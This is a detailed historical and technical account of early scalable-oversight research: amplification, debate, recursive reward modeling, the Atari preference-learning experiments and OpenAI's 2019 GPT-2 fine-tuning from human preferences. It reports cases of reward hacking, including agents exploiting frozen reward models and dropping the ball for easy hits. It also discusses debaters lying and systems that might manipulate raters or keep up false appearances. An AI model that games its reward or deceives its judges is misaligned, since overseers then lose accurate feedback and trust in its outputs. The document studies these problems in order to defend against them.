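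At DeepMind, Leike and colleagues built their plan around the same method, which they called reward modeling. The plan assumed that a model can learn what its user intends accurately enough, and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The second assumption may fail when the answer is only "yes" or "no", because checking such an answer may be as hard as finding it. They argued that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one. Explanations consist mostly of words, so this argument already gave some reason to work with language.

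### Tasks that nobody can judge

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorted tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can work out who won a board game, and a person can judge whether someone drives well. Neither can adequately judge a design for a city's transit system, and the paper called such tasks "beyond human scale". The city could build the system and see how it performs, but each new piece of data would take about ten years.

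In practice, people then choose a quick substitute. Users' reported satisfaction, for example, might be a fair guide to whether a service benefits society. But if engineers strongly optimise a system for reported satisfaction, it may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp was a small example of this problem.

Leike and colleagues listed several reasons why a person might fail as a judge. The work may be too technical, such as raw machine code, or its effects may come too late, as when introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. Irving illustrated the general worry with a graph in an April 2019 talk, *Safety at OpenAI*. In the graph, the reward that a person predicts diverges from the actual reward somewhere around human level. The graph is a sketch of what he expected and contains no data.

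People also judge badly on tasks well within their ability. Irving gave an example in *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, a March 2019 interview with Lucas Perry for the Future of Life Institute. Social scientists had answered job advertisements with pairs of CVs that were identical except for the name, and applicants with white-sounding names got significantly more calls back than those with black-sounding names. An AI system that learned from those employers would learn their bias. Irving suggested that a second system could warn the person judging, in words, to ignore the name and look at the applicant's education or experience.

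### Amplification

In 2018 OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published three related proposals for helping the judge:

| | What helps the person | What the person does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | copies of the agent in training, which answer subquestions | splits the question and combines the answers | a person with several copies does better than one copy |
| Debate | a second agent, rewarded for exposing errors | picks the winner | lying is harder than refuting a lie |
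| Recursive reward modeling | an agent trained earlier on simpler tasks | evaluates the result with its help | evaluating is easier than doing, and errors don't pile up |

Amplification is the oldest of these ideas. In their formal account, Christiano and colleagues write $H$ for the person, $X$ for the agent and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person working with several copies of the agent. Training runs four processes in parallel:

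1. The person receives a question, asks the agent a series of subquestions and composes an answer. The system records each decision.
2. A second network, $H'$, learns from these records to split questions and combine answers as the person does.
3. $H'$ takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the agent's help.
4. The agent learns to give those answers directly, without any subquestions.

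At first the agent's answers are random, so the person can answer only the questions she could answer alone. The agent learns to answer those. With its help, she can answer slightly harder questions, which the agent then learns to answer too. If all goes well, the agent ends up approximating a very large team of copies of the person. For example, if every question is split into five, six rounds of splitting produce $5^6$, or 15,625, small questions.

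The system has no outside measure of a good answer. Its goal is implicit in how the person splits questions and weighs the answers, so the agent has to learn her values along with the skill. The person and her assistants only have to do slightly better together than a single copy of the agent, since even a 10% improvement gives the agent something to learn from. In the version above, the agent imitates the answers it is given, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would instead learn a reward function from the person and her assistants, as in the 2017 method.

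For example, a person might need to answer the question "Where should I go on vacation?", with sixteen possible destinations. She can compare two places but not sixteen, so she splits the list in half and asks two copies of the agent to pick the best place in one half each. They pick Alaska and Bali. Each copy can handle eight places because it has learned from a person, or from $H'$, who split eight places into two groups of four. She then asks which place will be warmer in February, what each trip will cost, and whether anything could stop her from going to Bali. A copy answers that her passport won't arrive in time. She asks whether she can speed that up, learns that the expedited service takes two weeks, and chooses Bali. The agent then trains to answer "Bali" directly.

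This works only if she thinks to ask whether anything could stop her. If she doesn't, the agent learns an answer that nobody has checked for that problem.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. In a debate, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. Both agents can be copies of a single network that improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go. The agents choose their own answers and may give the same one, so the rules don't force either to lie. After training, a user can ask for the answer and skip the debate.

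Irving and colleagues worked through the vacation question themselves. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses. She can't win by switching to Hawaii, because Bob's answer of Bali was enough to defeat her first answer, Alaska.

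The judge hears nothing about beaches, prices or summer temperatures in Alaska. The judge can trust such a short exchange because a skilled opponent would have chosen the most damaging argument, and if that fails, the others would probably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur can watch one game between two Go professionals and guess which is stronger without understanding the moves.

In this version, nobody has to think of asking about the passport, because Alice can win by bringing it up. Irving and colleagues saw this as debate's apparent advantage over amplification. It still works when the right subquestion is too hard for a person to find. It also stays short when there are many options. With 1,024 destinations, the amplification tree is ten levels deep, while two agents still name only two places. (They added that amplification could gain the same advantage if a second agent learned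 to ask the most awkward subquestions.)

All of this depends on what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Let the judge $H$ be a program that can only do quick checks. On its own, $H$ can answer only easy questions. If an agent can propose a solution for $H$ to check, the pair can handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. A debate about question $q$ adds further turns:

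$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ and a further statement for whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge accepts her case. With enough turns and perfect play, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size, however long it takes.

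One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She must then say how many lie in each half. The true figures are four and two, so she has to lie about at least one half, and she says four and three. Bob challenges the upper half, 9 to 16, and she claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second group, and she claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges 15–16, and she has to name the prime. She says 15, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5. The judge has only had to do a few sums and check one number. For a billion numbers, the same procedure takes about thirty halvings.

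In this example, Bob can find the lie only because the theory assumes he knows the true counts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later revised the rules because the original framework assumed that an honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues themselves called the complexity arguments "analogies only".

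### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues proposed a third scheme, which stays closest to the 2017 method. A user trains a first agent, $A_1$, with ordinary reward modeling. When the user trains a more capable agent, $A_2$, on a harder task, $A_1$ helps the user evaluate the results. $A_2$ then helps evaluate $A_3$, and so on.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) gives the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. A person would have to read the whole book to judge it once, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so the user can train the helpers by ordinary reward modeling.

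They acknowledged two weaknesses. If the user and the helpers overlook some aspect of the novel, the writing agent may do anything with it. They also didn't know whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes in the next. They regarded the scheme as a form of amplification in which people evaluate outcomes instead of demonstrating how to reason.

### From reasons to language

The theory behind these proposals doesn't require natural language. Alice and Bob can count primes by exchanging numbers, and two copies of AlphaZero can debate a Go position by playing on until a novice can see who has won. Language becomes necessary when a person has to weigh reasons about matters that have no formal rules. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that natural language was the most important domain for this work because people use it to talk about abstract ideas, especially subtle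 moral ones.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues made the same argument in print a few months later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the paper on the GPT-2 experiments. They wrote that people will probably need natural language to give AI agents complex goals, because it is a rich medium for ideas that involve values. They considered language particularly important when an agent must communicate back to a human to make supervision more accurate, and cited the papers on debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling on this point. This is the clearest evidence from the time that the 2019 experiments were part of a safety plan, and it shows that Christiano and Irving did not invent the motive afterwards.

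The DeepMind group accepted most of the same premises but thought researchers could begin with games. Leike and colleagues discuss natural language as one of ten approaches to making reward modeling work. They expected it to make feedback quicker to give and models easier to interpret, and perhaps to help a reward model cope with unfamiliar situations. The OpenAI group's decision to start with language was more a judgement about priorities than something the premises strictly imply.

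Another problem with the idea that machines can put their reasons into words is that some good judgements don't come with reasons anyone can state. Irving raised this himself in his 2019 talk, giving the example of someone who predicts rain because, from past experience, it feels like rain. He noted that ordinary neural networks work in much the same way, and that alignment methods have to compete with them. He tentatively suggested letting a debater defend a claim by pointing to what a model trained on a certain set of data would predict, which the other debater could then dispute. As he described it, this would take an impractical amount of computing. If much of a model's capability comes from judgements it can't explain, a judge who hears only arguments will miss it.

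In 2022 Irving gave a more practical reason for working with language. He told Daniel Filan, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that alignment work on any task would also need language, so researchers always face "language plus X", where X is the task. If X is also language, they have less to build. For example, discussing a robot's behaviour with it requires one system that controls the robot and another that can talk about it, while discussing a summary requires only a model that handles text.

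This argument is about saving effort, and it holds even if language is no more important than robotics. Ziegler and colleagues gave other reasons in 2019, so Irving may have thought of this one only later. He also told Filan that by then DeepMind was working with models that handle images as well as text, and that he expected to apply the same language-based methods to them.

### Why it had to be tried

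Irving and colleagues didn't think theory could settle whether debate between AI agents would work with a human judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a judge may side with the agent that agrees with him. He may also fail to follow the argument. The researchers imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied, where one agent claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma on page 1,729. The agents would have to narrow the dispute to a single logical step that the judge could check without knowing what most of the words mean. The researchers expected this example to make readers uneasy.

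Leike and colleagues had similar doubts. They asked whether an honest agent would still win when the judge can't easily check the facts, and whether people could judge fairly between agents that are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and his colleague Amanda Askell suggested that the effect of debate might depend on whether the judge's ability was above some threshold. If it was, debate would correct the judge's biases and extend their reasoning; otherwise, the agents would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and debate would make the judgements worse. In his talk two months later, Irving said it felt as if people were close to the threshold, though he called the threshold idea mostly an educated guess. If he was right, small differences in the instructions or the choice of judges could decide whether the method was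 safe, and only experiments with people would reveal their effects.

Language models, however, were bad at arguing. In March 2019, Perry told Irving that he didn't see the technology of the day producing robust debates in natural language. OpenAI's announcement *AI safety via debate* (2018) had already described language modelling as "insufficient for this task", and the OpenAI group had tested debate on images of handwritten digits instead.

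Irving replied to Perry that researchers could use people as the debaters as well as the judge, to find out how judges behave without waiting for better models. He also suggested starting with very short debates, in which one model answers a question and another makes a single objection, perhaps only by pointing to the word or phrase that looks wrong. If a model learned to criticise its own answers in this way, that alone might improve them.

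The first reply is sound, but it is a reason to hire social scientists, which OpenAI was trying to do, and not a reason to fine-tune a language model in 2019. The second reply does justify fine-tuning, because models might soon manage short objections, and the same methods could be used for longer debates as models improved. Perry's objection was fair at the time but was soon outdated. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported on models that had learned to debate in text.

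Games, puzzles and images arguably make cleaner tests than language. Leike and colleagues recommended games because a hidden score lets researchers measure how well the learned reward matches the true one. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network, where they could easily compute the right answers. With images, OpenAI could model a judge less capable than the debaters by showing the judge less of the picture.

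*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* replies that some problems may appear only in realistic settings, such as a natural-language discussion of a question that involves values. A judge who sees six pixels of a digit has no political opinions about it and no preference for one answer over another. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in their puzzles, which a hand-written program split into parts. They wrote that the results gave no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks. They also expected that imitating a person on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model.

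Both sides of this exchange seem right, because the two kinds of test measure different things. Researchers can use a puzzle with a known answer to check whether the training procedure works, and if it fails there, nobody needs to try it on people. With text, they can test whether a clever argument will mislead a person, which a puzzle can't show. But an open-ended question has no hidden score, so it is much harder for researchers to tell whether the answer labelers prefer is better or only more persuasive.

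## Between the two papers: prototypes, Atari and the Reflection team, 2017 to 2019

Most of the published arguments for working with language date from 2018 and 2019, but Christiano had tried the method on text in mid-2017. That attempt produced little, and more than two years passed before the OpenAI group had a result to publish. In the meantime, its members tested parts of their safety plan on games, puzzles and pictures.

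### A prototype in mid-2017

After the Atari and robot experiments, Christiano planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and have a prototype of amplification running on language models by the end of that year. He gives both dates in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and says they were about 2.5 times too optimistic, which is roughly right. Counting from mid-2017, a one-year plan would have taken thirty months, until the end of 2019, and the GPT-2 paper came out in September 2019. The amplification prototype would have slipped to early 2021. Christiano says that by then the team had begun work on simple tasks in which people needed AI help with the parts.

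Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher who later led the work on GPT-2, helped Christiano build the first prototype. It used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory of what it has read. Christiano writes only that the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up, without saying what task they gave it or what went wrong. Poor writing may have been one difficulty. A comparison only shows which of the model's own samples is better, and if both ramble, the labeler has little reason to prefer either.

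The timing was also unlucky. Christiano places the prototype just before the release of the transformer, the architecture that GPT-2 and nearly all later language models use. A transformer uses all the earlier tokens directly instead of compressing them into one running memory, and it is much easier to train at a large scale.

### A team of "four-ish"

Irving, who had joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started a larger team in 2018 to fine-tune language models. Daniel Ziegler, later the first author of the GPT-2 paper, gave the best account of the team from that time in a November 2018 interview, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He had been at OpenAI for about four months. He had left a doctorate at Stanford after two weeks, then spent six weeks preparing for OpenAI's job interview by reading papers on deep reinforcement learning and reimplementing a handful of them.

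The safety team had about six members, with a couple more due to join. Most of its projects had involved one researcher, or "one researcher and a half". The language project had "four-ish" people, which Ziegler said was new. He was the team's first research engineer, and he built and tested prototypes so that Christiano and Irving could spend more time on the ideas behind them.

Ziegler said the team had moved on from simulated robots because "we don't actually care about making agents do back flips." They wanted to solve tasks that mattered, and language was a step in that direction. He said that language models were starting to get surprisingly good, and that the sooner the team began working with them, the longer it would have to make its alignment ideas work on them. The team planned to apply the 2017 method, along with "bigger mechanisms" for learning from human feedback, to models that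 produce language and might one day take feedback in words too. When Wiblin asked about those mechanisms, Ziegler described amplification and debate. Ziegler gave this explanation before the team had any results to justify, which supports Christiano's later account of the motive.

He said the team was "starting pretty simple" and had nothing groundbreaking yet. He also said that machine learning at the time could not support an amplification system trained to imitate someone thinking about a question for ten minutes.

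Much of the work was engineering. Christiano recalls that the team had to build a lot of infrastructure for training language models at scale, because GPT-2 was still in development and there was no finished model to use. Ziegler mentions that the safety team had just advertised for a software engineer, with no machine learning experience required. The tasks included building a website to collect data from people, making the training code faster and keeping track of experiments. This engineering work probably explains a good part of the delay, since the 2017 team could use standard games and published algorithms.

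### Debates over digits, cats and dogs

The first experiment on debate used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues wanted a judge with less information than the debaters, so they trained an image-recognition network to name a digit from only six pixels, picked at random from the pen strokes. It was right 59.4% of the time.

In the debate, both players see the whole image. One names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one. They then take turns uncovering one pixel of the strokes until six are visible, and the judge picks whichever of the two digits looks more likely. For each image, the researchers played the honest player against all nine lies and counted a success only if the honest player beat every one. With debate, the judge got 88.9% of images right. When only four pixels were uncovered, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

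A large part of this improvement came from a rule that the liar must name a digit at the start and stick to it. When the team instead counted any wrong answer from the judge as a win for the liar, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so the rule accounts for about half of the gain with six pixels and more than two-thirds with four. The lies that still succeeded mostly involved eights and nines. For example, a 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, probably because players could uncover only ink, so an honest player could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

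The debaters did not learn. A search program chose each of their moves by playing out 10,000 continuations against the judge. The experiment therefore showed what near-perfect players could do, but gave no evidence that a network can learn to debate. It also didn't show that training would make agents honest, because the researchers assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. The debaters also used pixels as evidence, which can't be false the way sentences can.

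To test debate with people and words, OpenAI built a website where two people look at a photo of a cat or a dog and a third, who can't see it, must decide which it is. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles, but each may reveal only one pixel per game. Suppose Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob, who must argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they go on until they disagree about a pixel that Bob can't explain away. One pixel is enough because a player who knows that a claim is false can use his pixel to expose it, and if he doesn't, he in effect admits that the claim is true.

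Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game, and that the honest side usually won. They played only informally and give no figures. They note that a reader could believe this about cats and dogs and still doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions.

### Amplification on puzzles

The first amplification experiments, also from 2018, replaced the person with a hand-written program. Christiano and colleagues used five kinds of puzzle. In one, the agent receives a fixed shuffle of 64 items and must work out where a given item ends up after many repetitions. The program splits the question in half. To find where item 5 is after twelve shuffles, it queries the agent for item 5's position after six. If the answer is position 40, it then queries the agent for where an item at position 40 would be after another six.

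The agent received no correct answers to the full questions. The program could look up simple facts, such as where one shuffle sends an item, and everything else depended on the agent's own answers to smaller questions. Training was stable, even though the training targets changed whenever the agent did and early errors could have spread. The agent learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly slower than an agent trained on the correct answers, but each question took about twice as much computation.

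The other result was that the method needed much less supervision. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the network that learned to split questions needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting, depending on the puzzle. A person writing one example a minute would need 400 hours to produce 24,000, which is laborious but possible. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more.

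Both networks were closely based on the transformer, an architecture the safety team had adopted since the LSTM prototype. The puzzles did not show whether people can split up messy questions at all. Ziegler pointed to Ought, a separate organisation run by Andreas Stuhlmüller, which was studying this without machine learning. In its experiments, people broke a question into smaller ones, and each participant worked only briefly on any part.

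### Demonstrations and preferences on nine Atari games

DeepMind, meanwhile, stayed with Atari. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to fix two weaknesses of the 2017 method. An agent that starts by moving at random shows the labeler little of the game, and comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per hour. The team, which included Irving and Amodei from OpenAI, added demonstrations from an expert game tester, who had recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. Six of the games were from the 2017 set, and the team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore.

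The agent first learned to imitate the expert, then trained as in 2017, on a reward learned from comparisons of its own play. It used a relative of DQN, an algorithm that estimates how much future reward each joystick move will bring. An extra term in the training kept the expert's move rated above the others in the situations the expert had faced. In some runs, a program also added comparisons without human labeling. It paired each clip from the 500 initial comparisons with a random clip of the expert's play and labeled the expert's as better, which raised the total to 1,500.

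About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They helped most when exploration was hard, as in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone produced no progress.

The table below gives average scores for the expert, for agents trained with demonstrations and 6,800 synthetic comparisons plus the free labels, and for agents trained with demonstrations and the game's own points.

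| Game | Expert | Agent, learned reward | Agent, game's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

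Ibarz and colleagues describe the results on Pong and Enduro as superhuman. This is true only in the sense that the agents beat this particular expert, who lost at Pong by eight points on average. On most of the other games the agents were far behind.

Seaquest shows why. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agent never learned to do so. The team had hidden the ends of games from the agent and replaced them with a small penalty, which the agent could more than offset by shooting more enemies in the time it saved by not surfacing. Comparisons also failed to convey how much more valuable it was to collect all the divers and bring them up, because a labeler gives the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100.

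Human labels worked better than synthetic labels only on BeamRider. On most games the two gave similar results, but human labels did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, mainly because labelers tried to guide the agent instead of judging clips by score alone. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, whether or not it scored. The agent found that it could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive. Rewarding apparent progress had helped in 2017 on the racing game Enduro, where getting close to another car does lead to overtaking it. It seems to be useful only when the intermediate step reliably leads to the goal. Labelers also gave wrong answers 5% to 10% of the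 time, but this did serious damage only on Montezuma's Revenge.

### A good reward model that stopped learning

The paper's most important result for the language project probably came from a test with frozen reward models. The researchers took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a good reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better than the original on any game, and it did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

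The 2017 team had seen something similar when they collected all their labels at the start, but that reward model had learned only from an agent's early play. The frozen models had learned from an agent's play all the way through to success. They were reliable in the situations that agent had reached, but a new agent could reach others. Some loopholes came from timing. The models were fairly accurate over a thousand steps but less so over 25, and in some games an agent could exploit rewards that came slightly too early or too late.

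Loopholes of this kind didn't last when labelling continued, because labellers saw them in the clips and voted against them. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen, although scores sometimes dipped for a while in the other runs. In the runs with human feedback, labellers judged a new set of clips only about every six hours, after roughly a dozen of the 500 rounds of training.

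The team also tried choosing clips by the disagreement between several reward models, but dropped this method because it was no better than choosing at random and slowed training. A reward model that reused layers from a network trained on photographs needed slightly fewer labels on a few games. Sharing weights between the policy and the reward model made training unstable. In Atari, imitating an expert helped the policy a great deal, but earlier training on other data was of little use to the reward model. Language models already go through an imitation stage, because they are pretrained to predict what people wrote.

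The labelers could see what was happening in each clip, and the researchers had a true score to check their labels against, so none of this is evidence about tasks that people can't judge.

### Experiments with people

In early 2019 all this work lacked expertise in human behaviour. In February Irving and Amanda Askell published a call for social scientists to join AI safety research. The following month Irving told the Future of Life Institute that nobody on the debate project had experience running experiments on people.

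In one of the few informal debates they had held, two people who knew quantum computing argued in front of a judge who didn't. The question was whether a quantum computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and Irving took the honest side. Early on, the judge slightly misunderstood how he had framed the question, and because the judge said little during the debate, nobody noticed. The misunderstanding made the honest case look harder than it was. Irving concluded that judges should probably talk to the debaters, though he agreed with his interviewer that a judge who reveals more also gives a dishonest debater more to exploit.

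He had two designs for a proper test. In one, two experts who agree on an answer flip a coin, and the loser has to argue for a false answer. The other uses questions where part of the right answer is beyond dispute. For example, the name at the top of a CV shouldn't affect a hiring decision. In his April slides, Irving added a way to measure the safety margin. Researchers would reward debaters more for winning with a lie than for winning with the truth, and keep increasing the difference until honest debaters stopped winning.

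Irving called this "a fairly weird experiment" by the standards of social science. The researchers wanted partly to find out how people reason and partly to engineer a procedure that works, so they were free to select the judges and train them as much as they liked.

### The Reflection team

Irving's slides of 24 April 2019 also contain the earliest known use of the name Reflection. Ziegler had spoken only of "the safety team" the previous November. The slides divide OpenAI into capability, safety and policy, and safety into four subteams:

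- Reflection, which learns what people want by asking them questions, and aims for answers they would endorse "after reflection".
- Clarity, which tries to interpret what goes on inside neural networks.
- Foresight, which studies how networks improve with scale, partly to help judge whether and when AGI might arrive.
- Robustness, which asks what can still go wrong when the objective is right, such as accidents during training or bad behaviour on unusual inputs.

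Irving led Reflection, according to the biography in Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024). He later left for DeepMind, and Christiano had taken over by May 2020, when Danny Hernandez of the Foresight team named him as Reflection's leader in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

In the slides, the team's basic method is still the 2017 loop, with debate and amplification to be added to it. In March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Irving told the Future of Life Institute that the team was working on what he called "zero step debate", in which one model produces an answer and a person judges it, with no opponent. Producing the answer is a standard task for a language model, and so is the reward model's task of reading text and predicting a number. Irving therefore hoped the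 safety team could adopt whatever language model was most powerful at the time. A longer debate might need a search procedure like the one in DeepMind's Go programs, but the team first wanted to see how much they could do with ordinary language models.

### Other groups working on text

Researchers outside OpenAI were also training text models on human judgements. In 2018 Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler collected five-point ratings and pairwise comparisons of machine translations. They found the two about equally reliable, but the ratings were easier for a reward model to learn from, contrary to what the 2017 team had found with robots. Using ratings of only 800 translations, they improved a translation system by more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on recorded conversations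 with people. They based the rewards on signs in the conversations, such as how positive the person sounded, and penalised the chatbots for moving too far from a pretrained model. The work most similar to OpenAI's was by Florian Böhm and colleagues, who published in September 2019, the same month as the GPT-2 paper. They fitted a reward model to people's ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it to train a summariser by reinforcement learning. People rated its summaries above those of a system trained on ROUGE, the usual automatic score, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary.

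## How the method was rebuilt for text in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to continuing passages from novels in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarising news articles or Reddit posts. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) presented all of these tasks as text completion, in which the model is given some text and writes what should follow. To get a summary, the program adds "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after the article and treats whatever the model writes next as the summary.

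### The procedure

The starting point was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which are the network's adjustable weights, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In the formulas below, $\rho$ is this pretrained model and $\pi$ is the policy, which begins as an exact copy of it. Training has four steps:

1. The program takes a prompt $x$ from the task's data, and $\rho$ writes four continuations. A labeler picks the best one.
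2. The reward model $r$ learns to predict the labelers' choices.
3. The policy writes continuations of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to score higher, with a deduction for moving away from $\rho$.
4. With online data collection, labelers go on judging samples from the current policy, and the program retrains the reward model from time to time. With offline collection, the program skips this step, so every label concerns a text that $\rho$ wrote.

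The team prepared $\rho$ in two ways before the first step. For the style tasks, they trained it further on BookCorpus, a large collection of books, so that it would already write like a novelist. They also lowered its temperature, to 0.5 for news articles and 0.7 for everything else. A language model computes a raw score for each token and converts these scores into probabilities, and dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them. At a temperature of 0.7, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 69%, 26% and 5%, so the model picks unlikely words less often. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a reconstruction of OpenAI's released code. In an informal test without the temperature step, the policy moved away from $\rho$ faster than expected and performed worse.

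### Picking the best of four

If $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for text $y$ after prompt $x$, the predicted probability that the labeler picks option $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used in 2017. Christiano and colleagues had noted that it was a special case of a more general choice rule, so going from two options to four needed no new theory.

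Suppose the four scores are 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their exponentials are about 2.72, 1.65, 1.00 and 0.61, which add up to 5.97. The first option therefore has a probability of $2.72/5.97$, or about 46%, and the others have about 28%, 17% and 10%. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeler's choice:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(b)\right]$$

The loss is 0.79 if the labeler picks the first option and 2.29 if the labeler picks the last. Training on a single choice changes all four scores. If the labeler picks the first option, training raises its score and lowers the other three. The second option's score falls the most because it was the highest of those three.

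Ziegler and colleagues print this loss without the minus sign. Minimizing the formula as printed would train the reward model to give the labeler's choice the lowest possible probability. The error must be only in the printed formula, because labelers clearly preferred the trained policies to the original GPT-2.

### A reward model that can already read

The reward model also starts as a copy of $\rho$, because judging text requires an understanding of language. GPT-2 turns its input text into a list of 1,280 numbers, and its last layer uses them to compute the probability of each possible next token. The team replaced this layer with a new one that computes a single number, so only about 1,300 of the reward model's 774 million weights start out random.

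The reward model reads the prompt and the continuation together. According to Hugging Face, it outputs a number after every token, but the program keeps only the last one, which the network computes after reading the whole text. Training goes through the few thousand labels only once, so that the network doesn't memorise them.

Comparisons don't determine the zero point or the scale of the reward model's scores. To set both, the program generates continuations for many prompts with the pretrained model $\rho$, scores them, and shifts and rescales the reward model's output so that these scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, if the raw scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the program halves every score and subtracts 1.5. A score of 1.2 then means that a text is 1.2 standard deviations above the average score for continuations from $\rho$.

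One part of the reward still came from a hand-written rule. Continuations in the style tasks were always 24 tokens long, so most would have broken off mid-sentence. To make the labelers' job easier, the program showed them only samples with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and cut each sample off there. During policy training, any continuation without such a full stop got a fixed reward of −1. For summaries, which could be up to 75 tokens long, the program looked for a line break between tokens 55 and 75 instead.

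### Training the policy with PPO

OpenAI researchers introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method, in 2017. PPO makes tokens more likely if the texts containing them earned more reward than expected. It ignores any further gain once a token's probability has changed by about 20% in a round of updates, so a single lucky batch can't change the policy much.

In each run, the policy wrote 2 million texts. For the style tasks, it wrote them in batches of 1,024, and PPO went over each batch four times, for a total of about 7,800 updates. Labelers saw far fewer texts. The smallest set of labels that worked well for both style tasks had 5,000 choices, which covered 20,000 texts, or 1% of the number the policy wrote. The largest set, for summaries, had 60,000 choices, which covered 240,000 texts, or 12%. In 2017, the share had been below 1%.

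PPO does not maximise the reward model's score alone. It maximises

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is how many times as likely the policy is to write this text as the pretrained model, GPT-2, and $\beta$ scales the deduction. Suppose a text scores 1.2 and the policy is about 400 times as likely to write it as GPT-2. The natural logarithm of 400 is about 6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the final reward is $1.2 - 0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$. A log-ratio of 12 would reduce the reward to zero.

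A text that has become less likely gets a small bonus, but the log-ratio can't be negative when averaged over everything the policy writes. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty.

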